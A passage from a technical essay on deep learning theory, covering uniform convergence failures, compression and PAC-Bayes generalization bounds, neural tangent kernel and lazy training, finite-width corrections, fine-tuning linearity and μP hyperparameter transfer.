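They then show the same effect in a neural network. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. After training, they moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network's accuracy on this new dataset was 0%, even with 60,000 points.

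This happens because the boundary between the two predicted classes bulges around each training point, far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. That point is 0.1 away, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so new points almost never fall where the bulges would cause errors. But the moved dataset has the same distribution as the original, so the argument about reversed noise applies here too.

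This second demonstration relies on a measured error rate, and both datasets are artificial. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that ordinary deep networks also learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has many small irregularities that depend on the training set. They have not proved this, and they note that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization. They do prove that even a linear classifier can generalize well without a useful uniform convergence bound.

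### Can uniform convergence be rescued?

The bound fails for the linear classifier because the classifier has a high error on one particular dataset and almost none on new data. This gap is harmless, and people normally worry about the reverse, a low error on the dataset and a high error on new data. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the true error exceeds the training error, would not be affected, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. In their example such a bound is trivially small, since every classifier in the class has a small true error. But the bound was supposed to establish that small true error, so assuming it here would be circular. They add that existing techniques bound both sides, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

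*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) instead applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second model that behaves much like the trained one but depends less on the training data. In expectation, the trained model's generalization gap is the surrogate's gap plus the differences between the two models' true errors and between their training errors.

Their clearest example uses strings of bits, labeled by whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier mislabels a string only if the string is not in the training set but its opposite (every bit flipped) is. With 100 bits and a million examples, its true error is below 10⁻²⁴. Uniform convergence still gives a bound near 100 percentage points, because the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier gets nearly all of the opposites wrong.

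The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training string with random bits and averages the classifier's predictions over these replacements. It has the same expected true error as the original classifier. On the set of opposites, however, its error is only about 2^−k, because the random bits rarely match the original ones. The formula that Negrea and colleagues derive bounds the original classifier's gap at about 1.3 points when 30 of the 100 bits are replaced, but the bound is vacuous when only 20 are.

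They also treat linear regression with more variables than examples, where a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Their surrogate is the model trained on the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They originally claimed that this worked under weaker conditions than an earlier theorem needed, but they restored the earlier theorem's conditions after another researcher found an error.

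This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence is useless, but it doesn't yet give a bound for a real network. Negrea and colleagues had to know how the data were generated, including the noiseless labels, to construct the surrogates. For photographs, nobody knows which details of the training data a suitable surrogate would have to be independent of.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

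The counting argument gives every model in a class the same allowance for error. A better way is to decide before seeing the data which models deserve a smaller allowance. Give each model h a share P(h) of the accepted risk δ, with shares that add up to at most 1, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share. The result, with probability at least 1 − δ for all models at once, is

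true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Theorists call P the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces this bound to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s and notes that it reduces to the ordinary bound for a finite class when the shares are equal. Wilson stresses that the prior need not describe how the data arose and that the training method need not use it. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

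A compression bound gives short files a larger share of the prior probability P than long ones. If C is the number of bits in the file that stores the trained model, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Wilson explains that one can calculate the bound by training a network by any method, measuring its training error and file size, and putting both numbers into the formula. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a file of 1,000 bytes, the formula adds 24 percentage points to the training error, so a training error of 2% would guarantee a true error of at most 26%. One must choose the file format before seeing the training data, or the format could contain the answers.

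Such a bound is vacuous on random labels, as it has to be. Random ten-class labels for 50,000 images contain 50,000 × log₂10 bits of information, or about 21 kilobytes. A network that reproduces them cannot normally fit in a smaller file, whatever its architecture, because one could recover the labels from the file and the images. At that size the allowance is 107 points, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 100%. If the labels are real, the file can be much smaller.

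PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a distribution Q over models, such as the trained weights plus random noise. One common version is

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. Suppose that P is centered on the initial weights and Q on the trained ones, and that both spread each weight by Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Then KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance from initialization divided by 2s². With 50,000 examples, a distance of 10 and s = 0.1, this is 5,000 and the allowance is 22 points. With s = 0.01 the allowance is 224 points. The bound is therefore useful only if the network still works with a fair amount of noise in its weights, which means that it must be at a flat minimum.

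Wilson argues that these two kinds of bound remove much of the mystery about deep learning, because many other models can also fit noise and still generalize. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on higher powers of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but on data with a simple pattern it relies on the low powers and predicts well. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, behaves like a neural network in the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10. It fits all the altered labels, and its test accuracy falls gradually as more labels are altered. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody knew a precise measure by which such large networks are simple, and Wilson proposes the size of the compressed file.

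I find this convincing as an answer to the random-label experiments. The bound explains why a compressible network generalizes, but it still leaves open a large part of the original question, which is why training finds compressible networks. Wilson suggests that flat, compressible solutions occupy a much larger volume of the space of possible weights, and he cites work in which guessing weights at random until the training loss was low gave competitive results. He says it is an open question why larger models favor compressible solutions more strongly.

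### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated the landmark non-vacuous bound for neural networks, using PAC-Bayes on MNIST. According to Wilson, their bound was non-vacuous for real labels and vacuous for random ones. It applied to a network with random weights, not to an ordinary trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter describe this network as further modified through optimization, and Dziugaite and Roy had to adjust the distribution of its weights to make the bound small.

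Wilson reports a much tighter bound from Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022). For a model with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, they bound the classification error at 16.6% with at least 95% probability. To get this bound from the simple compression formula above, the model would have to fit in a file of under 500 bytes, even if it made no training errors. A sharper formula for models with no training errors would allow about 1,600 bytes. Both formulas bound the error of the model that the file reproduces, so if compression changes the network, the guarantee covers only the compressed version.

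Language models have an advantage here because they train on so much text. For a model with a billion 4-bit weights trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the allowance would be 3.7% of the range of the loss if every token counted as an independent example. If only whole documents of 1,000 tokens counted as independent, the allowance would be 118%, and the bound would be vacuous.

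The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. One remedy is to mix a small uniform probability into every prediction. With 1% mixed in and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is at most about 22 bits, so an allowance of 3.7% is 0.8 bits per token. A bound is non-vacuous if it is below 15.6 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly.

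Tokens in a document depend on each other, however, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. Martingale inequalities allow for this dependence, but they bound the loss on a newly sampled next token after passages already in the training data. This is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues and Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) have adapted the bounds to losses with no upper limit and to dependent tokens. The resulting guarantees are non-vacuous for models with up to billions of weights. They concern the loss in predicting text, so they do not show that a model's answers are true or safe. Some of these bounds also become tighter as models grow. Under the simple formula, if developers increase the number of tokens in proportion to the number of weights, following one well-known scaling law, the allowance stays the same unless the number of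 bits per weight falls. For the allowance to shrink, larger models must therefore be more compressible per weight, and Wilson cites evidence that they are.

### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

A generalization bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound that uses only the training set, the trained model and the class it came from can be uniformly tight in overparameterized settings, where there are too few examples to determine the right model.

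The proof can be illustrated with a set of images labeled by coin tosses, where a learner sees at most half of them. An ordinary learner picks some labeling that fits the images it has seen. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error over the whole set is about 25% or more. A second learner has a preset labeling that it returns whenever it fits the training data. By luck, this labeling is correct, so the second learner's true error is zero. Somebody who sees only the training set and the resulting model cannot tell which learner produced it, so any estimate of the true error must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of them.

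A bound can do better if it also depends on the training algorithm, because it can then reflect which solutions the algorithm favors. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a tradeoff here too. If an algorithm learns some problems well from few examples, there are others on which no one can tell from the training data whether it has succeeded. One of their examples is a task with 11 possible labels, where the correct label is a weighted sum of the input numbers, modulo 11. With too few examples to determine the weights, a learner's error is either zero or about 91%. For the algorithms they consider, no estimate of the error has more than a 60% chance of being within 45 percentage points of the true value, while choosing between the two values by coin toss is right half the time.

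These theorems are consistent with the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10, because they allow a bound to be tight for one network and one kind of data if it is loose for others. The coin-toss labels are an extreme case, since real labels depend on the images, and a prior that favors compressible models in effect assumes that dependence. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly, by specifying the distributions for which a bound should be tight or what the algorithm cannot learn. They argue that their theorem applies to many published bounds, including some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, but acknowledge that others may disagree, or may not care about uniform tightness if they can check a bound on the network they have.

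### Which bounds certify, and which explain?

A held-out test certifies a particular network better than any of these bounds, because it gives a tight result for the network people will actually use. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds can certify an error rate without held-out data, but that rate is usually much higher and often applies to a modified network. They make sense as certificates mainly when examples are too scarce to set some aside.

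Gastpar and colleagues note that a validation set measures generalization after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. Nagarajan and Kolter list five criteria for a bound that explains generalization: it should be small, change with width and depth as the actual generalization gap does, apply to the original network, grow with the share of random labels, and shrink with more data at the same rate as the gap. In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all five.

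Compression bounds now come closest to meeting the requirements. They can be small, they separate real from random labels, and some improve with size. Their main weakness is the third requirement, because they bound the error of the compressed network rather than the original. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a small bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier. For a real network, test data can show whether compression changes the predictions, but then the evidence about the original network comes from the test data rather than the bound.

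Bounds based on the VC dimension or on the norms of the weights are vacuous for the networks in these experiments. The VC bounds are also the same for real and random labels, and the norm-based bounds can rise as the test error falls. Both kinds can still be informative for a small model with plenty of data. For VC bounds, the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples is a reasonable control parameter. This ratio must be well below 1 for the bound to be useful, and it is at least 1 for a network that can memorize its training set.

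## When does a wide network behave like a fixed kernel?

Generalization bounds take the trained network as given, but other theories describe how training produces it. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that if a network starts with suitably scaled random weights, then in the limit of infinitely wide layers, gradient descent changes its output exactly as it would change the output of a linear model with fixed features. Theorists can then write down a formula for the trained network. Whether the formula also describes a finite network depends on how much the network's derivatives with respect to its weights change during training.

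### From a network to a linear equation

Suppose a network with weights w gives the output f(x; w) for an input x, and training starts from the weights w₀. As long as w stays close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in w, though usually not in x. It is a linear model with the features ∇f(x; w₀), which depend on the random initial weights and not on the labels.

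Now train the network on examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, using squared loss and infinitely small steps (gradient flow). Call the error on example j the residual, r_j = f(x_j; w) − y_j. The weights then change at the rate

dw/dt = −Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j; w)

and by the chain rule the residuals change at the rate

dr_i/dt = ∇f(x_i; w)·dw/dt = −Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j

with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w). This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

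The only approximation so far is treating the steps as infinitely small, but K changes as the weights do. If K stayed at its initial value, the equation for the residuals would be linear, with the solution r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0). For two examples, K might have 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If the output is too high by 1 on both examples, each example's steps also reduce the other's error, and the errors shrink as exp(−1.5t). If the output is too high by 1 on one and too low by 1 on the other, the steps partly cancel, and the errors shrink as exp(−0.5t).

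These rates, 1.5 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of the matrix of K values. If the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, the training error falls to zero exponentially. After training, the output on any input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ r(0)

where f₀ is the initial network and X stands for all the training inputs. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, show that an infinitely wide network reaches this same function through many small steps, through steps on random batches or through a single step of Newton's method. For finite networks, the choice of training algorithm can affect the result.

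### Why the kernel can stay fixed

A short estimate shows when K hardly changes. Let R be the size of the initial error, D₁ the size of the first derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D₂ the size of the second derivative. To remove the error, the weights have to move a distance of about R/D₁. Moving them that far changes the first derivative by about D₂·R/D₁, which as a fraction of D₁ is

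κ = R·D₂ / D₁²

If κ is far below 1, the network can fit the data before its derivatives change noticeably. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derive this criterion by comparing how fast the loss and these derivatives change in the first training step. They call this behavior lazy training.

The effect appears even in a model with a single weight. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), start at w₀ = 1 and train the output towards 1. The initial output is 0, so R = 1. The first and second derivatives of f both equal 2α at the start, so κ = 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α). Training ends when α(w² − 1) = 1, at w = √(1 + 1/α). K is the square of the slope of f, and the slope is proportional to w, so K grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training.

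| α | κ | Final weight | Change in slope | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.32 | 232% | 1,000% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.0% | 2% |

At α = 50 the model is lazy even though it has only one weight, so laziness does not require width. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, but κ has the square of the first derivative in its denominator, so it falls as 1/α. This requires that the initial error not grow with α. Here it doesn't grow because the initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues made the initial output of their deep networks zero by subtracting it.

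The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the model has a second weight u, so that f = 50(w² − 1) + 50,000u², and u starts at 0. The slope in the direction of u is then zero, so training never moves u, and w trains as before. But the second derivative in that direction is 100,000, which makes κ equal to 10, so the model fails the criterion.

Training time matters too. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove that, as a fraction of the initial error, the outputs of the network and its linearized version differ by at most about κ times the square of the number of steps. At κ = 0.01 this bound reaches 100% after ten steps, even though the slope in the example never changes by more than 1%. They also prove a bound that holds for any length of training if the model can fit every possible set of labels, but its conditions depend on the direction in which the model learns most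 slowly.

### Width or output scale?

Wide networks become lazy because of how theorists scale their outputs. A two-layer network's output is the sum of the contributions of p hidden units, multiplied by a factor s. With s = 1/√p, each unit adds about 1/p to the square of the first derivative, so D₁² stays about the same as p grows. Moving one unit's weights leaves the other units' derivatives unchanged, so the second derivative does not add up across units in the same way. D₂ is therefore about 1/√p, and κ falls as 1/√p.

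With s = 1/p, both D₁² and D₂ fall as 1/p, but κ does not fall. The network can therefore be infinitely wide without being lazy, and it approaches a different limit in which the features keep changing. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with both scalings on inputs of 100 numbers each, labeled by a small network with three hidden units. As the width increased, the test error became large with s = 1/√p but stayed near zero with s = 1/p.

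The difference between the lazy and feature-learning regimes is easiest to see with two-dimensional inputs. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units on 15 examples labeled by a network with three. The units turned towards the three correct directions when their initial weights were small but barely moved when the weights were large, though the network still fitted the examples. Simon and colleagues point to proofs that nonlinear networks can learn some functions from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because the networks find the structure in the function.

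Chizat and colleagues also compared lazy and ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They widened two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, by a factor of seven to eight, and multiplied the output by 10⁷ to force them into the lazy regime.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
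| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The ordinary networks were clearly not lazy. But the gap of 28 to 34 points reflects more than the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks failed to fit even the training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to badly conditioned kernels, whose smallest eigenvalues are so low that parts of the error hardly shrink. They cite accuracies of 77.4% for a linearized network designed to avoid this problem and 84.2% for a different linear method based on random features.

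### A theorem that needs 10¹⁵ neurons

Proofs that wide networks are lazy are long, and it is easy to lose track of their conditions. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote such a proof in Lean, a programming language that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions. The theorem covers a two-layer network with p hidden units. With high probability over the initial weights, the sum of the squared residuals at time t is at most its initial value times exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average initial kernel. These are its conditions:

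| Condition | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|
| two layers, with the output divided by √p | usually have more layers |
| a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh | often use ReLU, which is neither |
| fixed biases (the constants added to each unit's sum) | usually train them |
| hidden units in identical pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so that the initial output is zero | rarely start this way |
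| squared loss and infinitely small steps | often use cross-entropy, and always take finite steps |
| bounded inputs, and λ₀ above zero | often meet the first, but someone has to check the second |
| a width above two explicit limits | are much too narrow |

The condition on λ₀ can fail. For example, if every hidden unit starts with zero weights and biases, the average kernel contains only the inner products between inputs, so λ₀ is zero whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. Zhu assumes the condition but cites proofs that it holds for tanh with Gaussian weights if no two inputs are parallel.

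Zhu calculated the widths the theorem requires for tanh networks and random points on a sphere, with a 1% risk of failure. For the initial kernel to be close enough to its average, the network needs about 200 million units for 16 points and up to 900 million for 32. For the kernel to stay close during training, it needs 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ units for 16 points and 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32.

This second requirement comes from a circular dependence. The kernel stays fixed if the weights move little, the weights move little if the residuals shrink quickly, and the residuals shrink quickly if the kernel stays fixed. Zhu breaks the circle by considering the first moment when the kernel could have drifted too far and showing that a wide enough network never reaches it.

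One can recover the width from the constants in the theorem. With m examples and labels of size 1, no hidden unit moves by more than 12m/(λ₀√p). The matrix of K values then changes by at most 14m times this distance, and the proof allows a change of λ₀/4. Putting these together gives

√p > 672·m²/λ₀²

For 16 points and λ₀ = 0.048, the lowest value Zhu estimated, the width p has to exceed about 5.6 × 10¹⁵. Because the bound on p contains fourth powers, either halving λ₀ or doubling the number of examples at the same λ₀ increases the required width sixteenfold.

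The width is so large because each step of this calculation assumes the worst case. It assumes that the entire error shrinks as slowly as its slowest part, that each unit moves as far as it can, and that the movements all change the kernel in the most harmful way. Zhu also found a sharper estimate for the initial kernel, which reduces the width needed for that step by a factor of about 50 for 16 points. The total width stays the same, because limiting the drift during training still requires 10¹⁵ units.

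This width is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with 10⁶ units may also be lazy. Finding where lazy behavior begins requires training networks of increasing width and measuring how much their kernels change. Zhu also shows that the linearization error given by the standard argument depends on how one measures weight changes. For the same network, the error grows as √p if one uses the largest change in any unit, but falls as 1/√p if one uses Euclidean distance.

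Writing out the conditions also exposed gaps in Zhu's own work. The version submitted for review assumed that the weights moved little, which the final version proves. Some of the submitted version's numbers were for clipped ReLU, an activation function the theorem does not cover.

### Depth divided by width

Unlike the infinite-width kernel, a finite-width network's kernel varies from one random initialization to the next and changes during training. Theorists have calculated the typical size of these effects for deeper networks.

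Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study the initial variation in fully connected ReLU networks with depth d and width n. For K(x, x), the kernel of an input with itself, they prove that

average of K² / (average of K)² ≃ exp(5d/n)

The sign ≃ means that the two sides differ at most by constant factors that do not depend on d or n. Without these factors, the formula cannot give the variation in a particular network, but it does show that depth divided by width controls the variation. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel remains random however large the network becomes, so a network can safely be treated as infinitely wide only if its width grows much faster than its depth.

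Roberts and Yaida, who developed their theory in collaboration with Hanin, calculate the constants for small d/n. For a deep ReLU network with one output, with the same learning rate in every layer and fixed biases, their formulas give

(standard deviation of K / average of K)² ≈ (11/3)·d/n

By this formula, K in a ten-layer network typically varies between initializations by 19% at a width of 1,000 and by 6% at 10,000. Reducing the variation to 1% would take a width of about 370,000. The formula leaves out all higher powers of d/n, so its estimate of 61% at a width of 100 is too large to trust.

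If the layers have different widths, Hanin and Nica replace d/n with the sum of 1/width over the layers. For ten layers of 1,000 units, the sum is 0.01. Narrowing one layer to 10 units raises the sum to 0.109, so a single bottleneck can add more to the sum than all the other layers together.

Averages can hide this variation. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) proves that the average of K(x, x) in a ReLU network has no finite-width correction. An experimenter who averaged K(x, x) over thousands of these networks would therefore find close agreement with the infinite-width theory, even though each network's kernel could be far from it. For other activation functions, and for pairs of different inputs, the average does change with width. Guillen and colleagues calculated the first correction in 1/n and compared the corrected theory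 with averages over at least 100,000 randomly initialized networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The theory matched these averages from widths of about 20.

That test covers untrained networks. For the change during training, Hanin and Nica calculate the effect of the first step on a single example. Relative to the average kernel, and per unit of learning rate, its average size is about

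(d² / (n·n₀)) × exp(5d/n)

again up to constant factors, where n₀ is the number of inputs. At fixed depth this falls as 1/n, while doubling the depth of a wide network roughly quadruples it. After the first step the calculation gets harder. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, describes an infinite chain of equations in which the rate of change of K depends on a third-order kernel, whose rate of change depends on a fourth-order one, and so on. At large widths theorists can cut the chain short. Each rate is also proportional to the residuals, so with squared loss the kernel stops changing once the network fits its training data.

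Roberts and Yaida use d/n to distinguish three regimes. As d/n goes to zero, the infinite-width theory holds and the network learns no features. When d/n is small but not zero, the first correction in 1/n is accurate and includes some feature learning. When d/n is large, networks differ so much between initializations that no simple theory describes them. They argue that most practical networks are in the middle regime. They checked their formulas numerically but left the plots out of the book, so readers have to repeat the checks themselves.

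A small d/n does not prove that a network is lazy. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width is about 0.008. But GPT-3 is not a fully connected ReLU network, and even in one, the output scale and the length of training also affect how far the kernel moves.

### What happened when researchers tested the kernel?

In a large 2020 study, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared infinite-width kernels with finite networks on image classification. The kernels did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Large learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made finite networks behave less like their kernels, so whether the kernel theory fits a network can depend on how it is trained, even when the architecture is the same.

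Also in 2020, Mariia Seleznova and Gitta Kutyniok varied the depth and the size of the initial weights in fully connected networks. When large initial weights made gradients grow from layer to layer, the kernels of deep networks were random at the start and changed considerably in training. When gradients shrank instead, the networks followed the kernel theory but soon became untrainable as depth increased. This fits the depth-over-width formulas, which assume initial weights between these two cases.

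Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran (2022) found that in realistic image tasks, test error fell faster for networks than for their kernels as the training set grew, so the gap widened. Using the kernel of a partly trained network did not close the gap. This is stronger evidence against the kernel theory than a difference in accuracy at one training set size, which a better kernel might remove.

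In 2023, Jonathan Wenger and colleagues tested whether wide versions of practical architectures show the benefits that the theory predicts, such as faster optimization, reliable uncertainty estimates and less forgetting of earlier tasks, and found that they did not. Guillen and colleagues count this study and Lee's among those that found considerable deviations from infinite-width predictions, and they propose finite-width corrections to address them. So far they have tested these corrections numerically at initialization, but most of the failures appeared during or after training.

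### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Claims that training is lazy now mostly concern fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a new task. There is some reason to expect lazy training here, because a pretrained model may start with a small error on the new task, and κ is proportional to that error.

Papers vary in how confidently they claim that fine-tuning is nearly linear. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests it is for language models. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) says more firmly that fine-tuning largely stays where the linear approximation works. *LARK* (2026), which proposes a way to choose reasoning chains for training a language model, includes lazy training among what it calls standard assumptions.

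*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), one of the main sources for the idea that fine-tuning can follow a kernel, extended the kernel theory to pretrained models. According to Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper proved that this can happen under certain conditions, including a meaningful prompt, but its experiments showed that it does not always happen.

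Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the difference directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting point. They then compared the model's outputs with those of its linearized version:

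| Task | λ | Distance moved | Output difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings fine-tuning closer to the linear model with little loss of accuracy. The table supports this, but the effect is small. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance moved by 87% but the output difference by only 17%. A penalty of 0.1 also reduced the distance, but the output difference increased.

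The remaining difference also seems large. Without a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54. If this is an average per review in natural logarithms, it is roughly the divergence between a 95% confident prediction and a coin toss. The theory doesn't rule out a difference this large, because the upper bound that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove grows with training time, whatever the penalty. The theory also assumes squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW.

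They also tried to predict how well fine-tuning would work from the initial kernel's condition number, roughly its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Across four tasks, higher condition numbers mostly went with lower accuracy. But on one of them, IMDb film reviews, the condition number varied from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which parts of the model they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They attribute this to a constant in the formula that they should have adjusted for each choice of parts to train. With only four tasks, the harder ones may also have had higher condition numbers for some other reason.

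A short distance between the old and new weights is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning is lazy. Comparing the model's outputs with those of its linearized version is a better test, but it must use the intended model and task. Classifying short texts with RoBERTa-base reveals little about training a language model on long chains of reasoning, the setting in which *LARK* makes the assumption.

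## Do infinite-size limits with feature learning describe finite networks?

In the kernel limit, features don't change during training, which makes the limit easy to analyze but a bad description of most trained networks. In 2018, several groups of theorists studied a different infinite-width limit in which the features do change. Engineers now use a method developed from that work to set learning rates for large language models. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum post from 2026, calls this perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. But the theorems cover networks that are much wider, relative to the length of training, than those the engineers train.

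### Units that move in the limit

A two-layer network whose output is s times the sum of its n units' contributions becomes lazy as it widens if s = 1/√n, but not if s = 1/n. The difference lies in how far each unit has to move. If every unit moves its weights a distance δ, the output changes by about s·n·δ. To change it by 1 with s = 1/√n, each unit has to move only 1/√n, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000. With s = 1/n, each unit has to move a distance of about 1, whatever the width. (The gradient for a single unit shrinks as 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow with n to move it that far.)

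With s = 1/n, the output is an average over the units. In the limit, it depends only on the distribution of the units' weights, which changes during training without randomness. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions between many particles with their average effect. At finite width, some randomness remains. For example, the initial output is an average of n random numbers, so it is typically about 0.01 in size at a width of 10,000 and zero in the limit.

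### The scaling rules for one layer

For a few years this theory covered only two-layer networks. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks by using the maximal update parameterization, or μP. A parameterization is a set of rules for how the initial weights and learning rates depend on width.

The rules follow from how a sum of n terms grows with n. A hidden unit multiplies each of its n inputs, which are of size about 1, by a weight and adds the results. The initial weights are random, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum about √n times a typical term. Weights of size 1/√n therefore give a sum of about 1. A training step changes each weight in a direction that depends on the input it multiplies, so the resulting changes to the terms tend to have the same sign and add up to n times a typical change. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models,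 changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The learning rate must therefore be proportional to 1/n to keep the change in the sum at about 1.

At a width of 1,000, for example, a learning rate of 0.001 changes the sum by about 1. At a width of 10,000, the same rate would change it by about 10, much more than its original value, and a rate of 0.0001 would change it by about 1 again. If the rate fell faster than 1/n, the features would stop changing as the width grew. μP uses the largest updates that stay bounded as n grows.

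*Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) gives the rules for each kind of layer. Brackets show the usual default where it differs.

| | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance of the initial weights | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/n | 1/n² (1/n) |
| learning rate, plain gradient descent | grows as n (constant) | constant | falls as 1/n (constant) |
| learning rate, Adam | constant | falls as 1/n (constant) | falls as 1/n (constant) |

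They illustrate the problem with the defaults using a linear network f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights and x is a single number. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple θ of U to V, so the new output contains the term θ(U·U)x. The entries of U have size about 1, so U·U is about n. At a width of 1,000, one step therefore changes the output by about 1,000θx. μP divides the learning rate for V by n, which reduces the change to about θx.

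### From a limit to a recipe

If the right scaling is built into the rules, the best remaining constant should approach a fixed value as the width grows, so hyperparameter transfer should work. When Yang and colleagues trained small image classifiers with the default rules, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192. They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training. The copied settings were therefore good, but it is unknown whether they were the best, because nobody could afford to tune the large model directly.

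None of this follows from the theorems, which let the width go to infinity while everything else stays fixed. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists the depth, the number of training steps and the input size among the fixed quantities, and assumes a batch size of one. In real training, the number of steps can exceed the width. A typical test model in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) has a width of 2,048 and trains on 20 billion tokens in batches of about a million, which takes roughly 19,000 steps, or nine per unit of width.

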